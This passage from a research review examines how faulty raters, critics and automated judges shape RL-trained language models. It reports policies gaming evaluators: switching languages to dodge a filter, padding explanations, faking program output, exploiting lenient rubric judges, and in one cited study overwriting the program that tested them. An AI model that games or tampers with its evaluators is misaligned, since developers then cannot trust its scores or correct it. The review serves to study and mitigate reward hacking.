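Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. A policy that learns to leave out awkward details could therefore go undetected by both the rater and the critic. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when a rater pools the systems' findings.

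### When the assistant is wrong

A critic gives a rater more information, but it can also replace the rater's own judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google DeepMind by having people check sentences from Gemini's answers. A fact-checking model with web search judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But people did better than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

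The researchers tried nine kinds of assistance on those 280 sentences. Only one raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and quoted evidence but not the model's reasoning or verdict.

Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence were about 85% accurate when the model was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the model was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters, who scored 61.5%. Raters who saw only the evidence were 79.3% accurate when the model was right and 64.0% accurate when it was wrong.

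Practice changed the results. In a later wave of the study, unassisted raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, which came from having the model judge the sentences it was confident about and assisted raters judge the rest. The same split with unassisted raters reached 89.3%, but those raters came from the first wave. With unassisted raters from the last wave, it reached 90.3%.

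*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found a similar imbalance on more varied questions. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the suggestions were wrong. Splitting each question into smaller parts, with people handling the parts where the model had low confidence, added 25 points on questions about long passages but nothing on deception-detection tasks.

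*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases in which the defendant never responds, is more encouraging. Assisted reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them.

That balance depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If a policy trains on assisted raters' judgments, outputs that fool both the rater and the assistant become more common, and assistance helped least with those outputs.

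### Whose outputs the assisted raters judged

None of these studies trained a policy on assisted raters' verdicts and then measured the raters' accuracy on its new outputs.

| Study | What people judged | What shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Summaries by models and people | Imitation of human examples, and some deliberate deception |
| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT's code | Ordinary RLHF, and then contractors who inserted bugs |
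| Jain and colleagues | Sentences from Gemini's answers | Gemini's ordinary training |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed test questions | No training against raters |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Math solutions, without assistance | Known answers and a small verifier |

The code study comes closest. A rater had already caught its natural bugs, so they leave out the errors that a policy could exploit. But CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". Critics can therefore find mistakes that unassisted raters missed, though they may not find mistakes that a policy learned to make while training against raters who had a critic.

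Extending the earlier hard-prompts example shows how much this could matter. In that example, 10% of the base policy's outputs are convincingly wrong, and raters approve 90% of those. Suppose the raters now have a critic that catches 80% of the convincing errors, and they approve a caught error only 5% of the time. Critic A misses errors at random, so any convincing error has a 20% chance of getting past it. Critic B always catches the same 80% and always misses the rest, which might be omissions. Training again weights each output by $e^{10 \times \text{approval}}$.

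| | Raters' error before training | Raters' error after training | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 13.5% | 51.5% | 45% |
| Critic A, random misses | 6.7% | 5.0% | 99.7% |
| Critic B, consistent misses | 6.7% | 21.6% | 80% |

Both critics are useful and would score equally on a test of ordinary outputs. But with Critic B, the share of outputs with errors it always misses grows from 2% to 19%.

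Updating the critic as the policy changes could help. McAleese and colleagues did this on a small scale, twice replacing the critic that contractors had to get bugs past. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to write flawed solutions for training critics. Researchers could also reward a sneaky prover for errors that get past a person and a critic working together, then measure how many of its errors the pair catches. This would need many human judgments, or a reward model fitted to them.

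## Training against evaluators with planted errors

Researchers who plant an evaluator's errors themselves can change the kind of error while keeping its frequency fixed. This was not possible in the studies of raters and critics, where the errors came from the evaluators' own limits. Researchers choose a task that a program can score perfectly and make some of the program's verdicts wrong according to a known rule. They then train a policy on the altered verdicts and use the original ones to measure the policy's true accuracy.

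Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program's pass or fail result replaces the reward model's score. The usual algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and rewards each one according to its *advantage*, or how far it scores above the group's average.

### Why random errors weaken the signal

The simplest planted error is a random flip. Let $f_p$ be the false positive rate, $f_n$ the false negative rate, and $r^*$ the true reward, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A right output passes with probability $1-f_n$ and a wrong one with probability $f_p$, so the average reward is

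$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f_p + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - f_p - f_n.$$

$f_p$ is the same for every output, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves $J$ times the advantage a perfect evaluator would give. $J$ is also the gap $a-b$ between the approval rates for right and wrong outputs, which is zero at the rater ceiling.

Suppose a quarter of the policy's answers to a problem are right, and the evaluator accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The average reward is 0.9 for right answers, 0.2 for wrong ones, and 0.375 overall. Right answers therefore average 0.525 above the overall mean, compared with 0.75 under a perfect evaluator. The ratio $0.525/0.75$ is 0.7, which equals $J$.

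GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the flips change, so in this example the signal in a large group falls to 63% of its clean strength instead of 70%. As *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) points out, scaling by $J$ is exact only for methods that subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how $J$ affects a whole training run. In the model, wrong outputs disappear if $J$ is positive, keep their share if it is zero, and take over if it is negative. A lower positive $J$ slows training but doesn't change the end result.

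That conclusion assumes no penalty for moving away from the base policy. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy's odds of a right answer are the base policy's odds multiplied by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the base policy is right 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.2, the optimal policy is right 97% of the time with a perfect evaluator ($J = 1$) and 75% of the time with $J = 0.5$. More training steps would not close this gap, because both figures are for optimal policies.

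Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 programming problems for 1,410 steps. They did five runs per setting.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
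| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the evaluator was only ten percentage points more likely to pass a wrong program than a right one, yet training destroyed nearly all of the trained model's ability, so the sign of that difference matters a great deal. The other rows also fit the model, but the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up.

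The two evaluators with $J = 0.3$ gave slightly different results, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards may explain this. When most programs are wrong, false positives make those rewards vary more, which shrinks each advantage. If every problem started at 12.8% accuracy, the evaluator with only false negatives would give a signal about a quarter stronger in the groups of eight they used. The difference in harm would then depend on how often the policy is right.

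### Heavy flipping and its exceptions

Some policies can learn even when many of the evaluator's verdicts are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates from 5% to 50% on a task scored with unit tests. The best reward during training was between 0.84 and 0.91 in 23 of the 25 combinations. However, the best reward doesn't show whether performance later declined, and nearly all of the combinations were run with only one random seed.

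In that sweep, swapping the false positive and false negative rates helped in some pairs and hurt in others, so the results don't support a general rule about which error is worse.

The effect of flipped verdicts also depends on whether they cover whole groups or individual outputs. In the same work, flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by at most 2 points, while flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although its $J$ is higher. Groups in which every output is wrong probably explain the difference. Flipping all the verdicts in such a group leaves them equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. Flipping only one rewards a wrong output above the others.

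The exceptions are large enough that $J$ alone cannot predict how a run will turn out. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of verdicts, although $J$ was still 0.4. Losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO* ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Those runs had a KL penalty and a fixed length, and left out a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

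Random rewards have a $J$ of zero and should teach a model nothing, but Shao and colleagues found that they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that the gain largely vanished on a newer exam and that other model families gained little or got worse. The test problems may already have been in Qwen's training data. Given 60% of each problem's text, it completed 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the gain to the training algorithm strengthening behaviors the model already had.

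A developer who knows the evaluator's error rates can correct the rewards for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each verdict $r$ with $(r-f_p)/J$, where $f_p$ and $f_n$ are the false positive and false negative rates and $J = 1-f_p-f_n$. The result equals the true reward on average. When both error rates are 40%, a pass becomes 3 and a fail becomes −2, so the corrected rewards vary widely. GRPO's rescaling would cancel the correction, so the paper applies it after that step. A second method in the paper needs only the false negative rate.

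Both methods assume that the evaluator's chance of error depends only on whether the output is correct. If it also depends on other features of the output, some bias remains. Zhu and Kang planted errors of this kind by replacing reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that the second method failed in that setting even with the true error rates.

### Errors tied to a feature of the output

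A policy can learn to produce the kinds of output that an evaluator wrongly accepts, but it cannot learn to trigger errors that occur at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of error on one task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four outputs per problem. They set the difficulty so that the models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect evaluator.

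The evaluators with planted errors followed these rules:

- **Random:** flip 20% or 50% of the verdicts on wrong answers, or on right ones.
- **Rejection by format or language:** fail right answers that use a common layout marker, or that lack it, or that are in English.
- **Tolerance:** pass wrong answers that are close enough to the true sum.
- **Word:** pass any output that contains a particular word.

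After training, they tested each policy on 500 new problems, with 16 outputs per problem.

| Evaluator during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers with the layout marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the sum | 69.2% | 54.3% |
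| Passes any output with a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any output with a programming language's name | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Consistent false negatives did too, because the policy learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. In the most extreme case, the evaluator rejected every correct answer in English. Its false negative rate began near 100%, so $J$ was close to zero, but accuracy still rose after a longer delay. Qwen got past the evaluator by switching to Chinese, and OLMo did so by adding repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

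Consistent false positives did lasting damage. With the tolerant evaluator, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output in a group then earned the same reward, so no output had an advantage and learning stalled at a plateau. The Qwen plateau represents less improvement than it appears to, because the untrained model already reaches 53.3% accuracy when sampled with less randomness.

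The two word rules led to very different behavior because each policy did more than add the word to its usual answer. The policy trained with the polite word opened politely and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The policy trained with the programming language's name wrote something resembling a program and then made up the program's output. Training reinforced this until the second policy almost never answered correctly, which Egashira and colleagues call *collapse*.

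Initial error rates did not predict these outcomes. The rule that caused collapse had a very low false positive rate at the start. Another test halved the tolerant region so that the evaluator accepted errors on only one side of the true sum. The evaluator then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided region pushed them to always overestimate or always underestimate.

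Three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern, although the larger model trained for only 250 steps.

### Starting frequency and advantage

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each feature's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of the outputs that have the feature. They computed each output's advantage within its group, using the perfect evaluator's scores. For example, if two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of $(1+1-1)/3$, or about +0.33. A positive value means that the phrase tends to accompany right answers.

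They then did about 60 training runs, each with an evaluator that passed any output containing a different three-word phrase. They describe four of the runs in detail. This report adds the product of the two measures.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Product | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
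| Adds a number to the running total | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |
| Promises to check the work | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| Repeats part of the prompt's instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |

The first two phrases appear with correct work. Rewarding them made them more common and left the policy at a plateau. The third appears with wrong answers, but it was too rare, so the policy never adopted it and learned to solve the problems without it. The fourth has nearly the same conditional advantage as the third but was about twice as common, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering.

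The product of frequency and advantage is a poor guide to the size of the damage, although Gupta and Joshi summarize this result as damage following that product. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them. The product is largest for the second phrase, which caused only a plateau. Going from −0.008 to −0.017 changed the outcome from almost no harm to collapse, which looks more like a tipping point than a proportional effect.

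Rad and colleagues' model may explain the tipping point. In it, when several kinds of output earn full reward, GRPO favors whichever is already most common. With two kinds, the share $s$ of one of them changes at a rate proportional to $s(1-s)(2s-1)$, so it shrinks if it is below one half and grows if it is above. Here the two kinds are right answers and wrong answers that contain the phrase. If right answers start at 16% of outputs, like OLMo's, and rarely contain the phrase, then wrong answers with the phrase make up about a quarter of the rewarded outputs when the phrase appears 5.9% of the time, and nearly half when it appears 12.8% of the time. The phrase could probably take over even from slightly under half, because the same phrase works on every problem while the right answer differs each time.

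Making the error less reliable weakened the effect. When the rule for the programming language's name applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies no longer exploited it. An exploit that never produces right answers then earns a reward only half the time, so a policy that can solve more than half the problems earns more by solving them.

Using the perfect evaluator on some training steps also helped. With it on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued mostly improved after a delay instead, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. The policies usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty evaluator then passed everything, so only the perfect one provided a training signal.

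### Explanations with a computable true score

An explanation, unlike an arithmetic answer, can be partly right. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. An access-control program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the request's target. For each of the 124,416 possible requests, the researchers can compute every smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are. The policy explains a decision by citing features, and its true score is the F1 of the cited features, with penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

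They then made seven faulty evaluators. Before training a policy, they measured how often each evaluator preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each evaluator for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. The scores below come from 96 held-out cases, and where two scores are listed, they come from two separate runs.

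| Evaluator during training | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses a program with one rule missing | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 9% | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
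| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 31% | 0.641 |
| Rewards recall only | 13% | 0.692 |
| Rewards any sufficient set of features | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |

The policy exploited two of the evaluators, one that rewarded only recall and one that rewarded sufficiency. Neither penalized irrelevant features, so the policy learned to cite more of them. An explanation that cites eight features, including the three that settle the decision, has perfect recall but an F1 of about 0.55. Both evaluators' scores rose substantially while the explanations got worse. On the held-out cases, the recall-only evaluator gave the trained policy 0.974 when its true score was 0.692, and the sufficiency evaluator gave 0.940 when the true score was 0.667.

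The evaluator that checked only the decision failed differently. Nearly every output gave the right decision, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no signal. The evaluator with a missing rule gave scores that were far too low, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly, so it did no measurable harm.

Evaluators that misread features did about as much damage as the exploited evaluators. With ten features and a 15% error rate, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading. These errors are random for each feature but not for the whole output, because their effect on the score depends on how many features the explanation cites, so the simple scaling by $J$ doesn't apply. Arunkumar and colleagues still conclude that overly generous evaluators are worse, because the recall-only run did similar damage even though half of its steps had no signal. They estimate that generous evaluators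 did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error that reached the policy.

That ratio is uncertain. In a second software framework, generous evaluators again did more damage, but the interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency evaluator lowered the true score by 0.017 to 0.096 in all ten repeat runs, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect, including numerical precision and adapter size, but none accounted for it.

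The padding also carried over to real public access policies, where the true score did not reveal it. The model trained on sufficiency cited nearly every feature there and got the highest F1 of any version, 0.779 compared with 0.728 for the base model. Most of the features it cited did matter, and even an exact score can reward padding when the task is that easy.

### Whether the policy can reach the error

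An evaluator's false positives are harmless if the policy never produces the outputs it misjudges. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with an instruction-tuned model, it never wrote the programming language's name, and training went as if the evaluator were perfect. With the tolerant evaluator, the same model did worse than the base models because it could already produce nearly correct sums. Rewarding outputs of a particular length mostly just delayed learning, since length is hard to control. The main exception was a target near 300 tokens, about the length the policy's answers reached with a perfect evaluator.

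Greater ability can also help a model exploit an evaluator's error. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat runs, a weak starting model barely exploited the sufficiency evaluator, with damage of 0.017. More supervised training raised the model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage rose to 0.087.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Khalifa and colleagues let policies overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight policies learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In a second experiment, the researchers first trained six models on examples, only 1.2% of which contained such cheating, and two of the models began cheating within 100 steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in judges, and policies found six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to find.

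In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote checkers with deliberate bugs and let simple search methods choose among ready-made answers, some of which exploited the bugs. On mathematics, the reward reached 0.967, but only 15.4% of the answers were correct. In a separate test, the search found an exploit within four tries in every trial. Ray did not train a language model, so the experiment does not show how often a policy would write such answers itself.

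Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer outputs than a small audit can. A run like that of Egashira and colleagues samples 128,000 outputs, so a feature that appears once in 10,000 outputs would turn up about 13 times even if training never made it more common. A feature that appears once in a million would turn up in about 12% of such runs, so the outcome of training could depend on luck.

### How far the pattern extends

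Gupta and Joshi find the same broad pattern across their 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. The damage from consistent errors that a policy cannot trigger falls in between. Within each kind of error, the error rate mainly affects how much damage occurs. When Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong ones, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. Each wrong reference rewards one particular answer to one problem, so the policy cannot exploit it on other problems.

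The evidence covers a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from one run or one pairing of policy and judge. Planted rules are also simpler than most real evaluators' errors, which can overlap and depend on the question. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for the polite word, Qwen avoided both by answering in Chinese, while OLMo collapsed.

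The reliance on Qwen matters especially because the damage depends on what a policy already tends to write. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, but it did not start cheating after training on the examples that contained cheating, although two Qwen models of similar size did.

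## Automated judges tracked while a policy trains against them

Unlike planted errors, which follow rules that researchers wrote, a language model judge's errors come from the model itself, and nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can still measure how these errors change during training by having a more reliable evaluator, kept out of the training loop, grade the same outputs at regular intervals. This is the most direct way to measure how a policy changes an evaluator's error rate, although the evaluators in these studies are models, not people.

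### Grading against a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked judges that grade answers against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one question. For a medical question, the criteria might be "names two warning signs that call for emergency care" (5 points), "advises against driving to hospital alone" (3 points) and "recommends a follow-up visit" (2 points). The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of points earned:

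$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not. If an answer names only one warning sign and the judge credits the first criterion anyway, the answer gains five undeserved points.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The policy never saw the rubrics. For each subject, the researchers did two runs that differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference.

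Every 25 steps, the judge and the panel graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues then identified the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the figures below are cautious estimates.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
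|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's overall agreement before training was high, at 82.9%, mainly because most medical criteria were unmet and it rejected most of those correctly. It wrongly credited 10.3% of all the criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the untrained policy met 30% of the criteria, which is close to the study's own figures, the judge credited 33.5% of them, and 31% of those credits were wrong, compared with 39% of the first new credits.

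Some of the later rise may have happened only because the policy ran out of real improvements. If new credits fall from 1,000, of which 390 are wrong, to 500, of which 325 are wrong, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65% even though the judge makes fewer new mistakes. The panel's scores did level off in the weak-judge runs, so this probably contributed, but it does not explain why the policy also got worse on a separate test.

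That test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near there. The decline did not show in the weak judge's own scores, which were highest at or next to the final checkpoint. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but under the weak medical judge their wrong share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

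Language models then sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion that had several parts, as in the example with one warning sign. In 35%, it treated something the answer left out as stated. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policy apparently produced more of the answers that the judge already misjudged, as the reweighting formula predicts, rather than discovering a new trick.

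The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a reference judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same kind of answers without seeing the rubric. Under both weak judges, it stopped shrinking mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

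### What the strong judge did not fix

With the strong judge, roughly a fifth of new credits were still wrong, but the rubrics were a larger problem. The panel of three models preferred the final medical policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained one for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

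About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content, so a policy could earn most of the points by adding material. Answers under the strong judge grew to 2.8 times their original length, and the number of incorrect claims rose. A perfectly accurate judge would not prevent this, because the rubrics themselves set the wrong standard.

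The size of this reversal is uncertain. In the comparisons without rubrics, judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but it penalizes almost exactly the trained policy's main fault, so other instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained policy. Each configuration also had only one training run.

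### A model trained on its own verdicts

The rubric study used another group of language models as its reference. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) avoided that weakness by using grade-school math problems with known answers.

The design is a form of *self-play*, in which one model is both policy and judge. In each iteration, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then graded them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and used direct preference optimization to train the policy to prefer the accepted one. After two iterations, a program compared the policy's answers to 1,319 new questions with the known solutions. Training did not use the results of this comparison.

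The policy had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, a restriction meant to keep its accuracy low. Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Zhou also had other models grade the wrong answers from one of the runs.

| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
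| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so a shift toward harder questions probably doesn't explain the rise. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were tidy and shorter on average, but contained faulty arithmetic. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded the policy for matching the known answers, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen, so the judge's rewards caused the change.

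The outcome also depended on chance. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the false positive rate rose from 54% to 75–82% in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### A ceiling set by the policy's error rate

Zhou derives a limit on how far the judge's approval can exceed the policy's accuracy. The average approval rate is again $ca + (1-c)b$, with $c$ the share of right outputs and $a$ and $b$ the approval rates for right and wrong ones. Subtracting the true accuracy $c$ gives the gap:

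$$\text{gap} = ca + (1-c)\,b - c = (1-c)\,b - c\,(1-a).$$

The first term counts wrong outputs that the judge approves, and the second counts right outputs that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge approves everything, so $a = b = 1$ and

$$\text{gap} \le 1-c.$$

Before training, $c = 0.209$, $b = 0.651$ and $a = 0.964$, so the gap was $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036$, or about 0.51. Training raised it to 0.735, close to the maximum of about 0.79.

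When the policy could reason before answering, it was right 83.6% of the time on a similar set of problems, so the gap could be at most 0.164. After training, the gap was only 0.086, even though the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The gap can therefore be small even when the judge is easy to fool, if the policy gives few wrong answers.

Zhou calls the limit falsifiable, but no experiment could break it if the researcher uses the policy's current accuracy, because approval cannot exceed 100%. The empirical claim is that accuracy does not fall during training, which lets a developer calculate the limit beforehand. If accuracy dropped from 80% to 50%, the gap between approval and accuracy could exceed the original limit of 20 percentage points.

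### A ceiling set by the judge's own errors

The policy's error rate limits the gap but does nothing to keep the judge from approving every wrong answer. Zhou obtains a limit on the false positive rate by changing how the judge works. Let the judge write its own answer $S$ and approve the policy's answer $y$ only if the two match. If $y$ is wrong, approval requires $S = y$, which means that $S$ is wrong too. If the judge also chooses $S$ without being influenced by $y$, the chance of this is no greater than the judge's ordinary error rate:

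$$b = P(S = y \mid y \text{ wrong}) \le P(S \text{ wrong} \mid y \text{ wrong}) = 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is how often the judge solves the problems that the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% when it had room to work, so the ceiling is about 7%. The measured false positive rate was 1.2%, because the judge must make not just any mistake but the same one as the policy. On questions with two options, a wrong judge always makes the same mistake, and the rate would equal the ceiling.

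Independence matters because a judge that has read the policy's answer may be swayed by it. Zhou tested this by telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject when unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers, ten times the ceiling, so the answers it was shown must have influenced its verdicts. When the judge had to write "My answer:" and commit to a solution before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. In three training runs where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

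Adding more judges does not provide the same protection. Suppose that each judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with a probability $q_i(t)$ that rises with how plausible the answer looks, $t$. If an answer needs every judge's approval, the panel's false positive rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\prod_i q_i(t)\Big] \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}_t[q_i(t)].$$

The right side is the rate the panel would have if its judges' errors were unrelated. The panel does worse because an answer plausible enough to fool one judge tends to fool the others. The panel of three judges in the table let through 55% of wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if their errors were unrelated. Training directly against the panel raised its false positive rate from 41% to 73% over three runs. It also raised the false positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, from 56% to 85%.

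The commit-first method had favorable conditions in this study, because the judge could solve 93% of the problems while the policy, which could not reason, solved 20%. Developers usually need help when the policy is at least as capable as its evaluator. Zhou tested judges of different strengths with best-of-16 on programming problems. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first cut the gap between the judge's approval and the programs' test results from 0.38 to 0.23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which mostly wrote wrong solutions, committing first increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most medical advice.

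### When a judge's accuracy did not predict the result

More accurate judges often train better policies. *VeriCUA* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with executable checks while an agent trains to operate a computer's graphical interface. A version of the judge that had received its own training agreed with the checks more often than a version that relied on instructions alone. Training with the first version raised the agent's success score from 43.9% to 47.1%, and training with the second raised it to 45.7%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of judges that had the correct answers, in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse and those with 92% or more improved it.

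Other runs in the survey suggest that smaller differences in accuracy are a poor guide to how well a judge trains a policy. One checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based program, but training against it improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than training against the program. A judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. A third judge, which scored each step of a solution, resisted attacks that searched for its weaknesses, but a policy exploited it during training.

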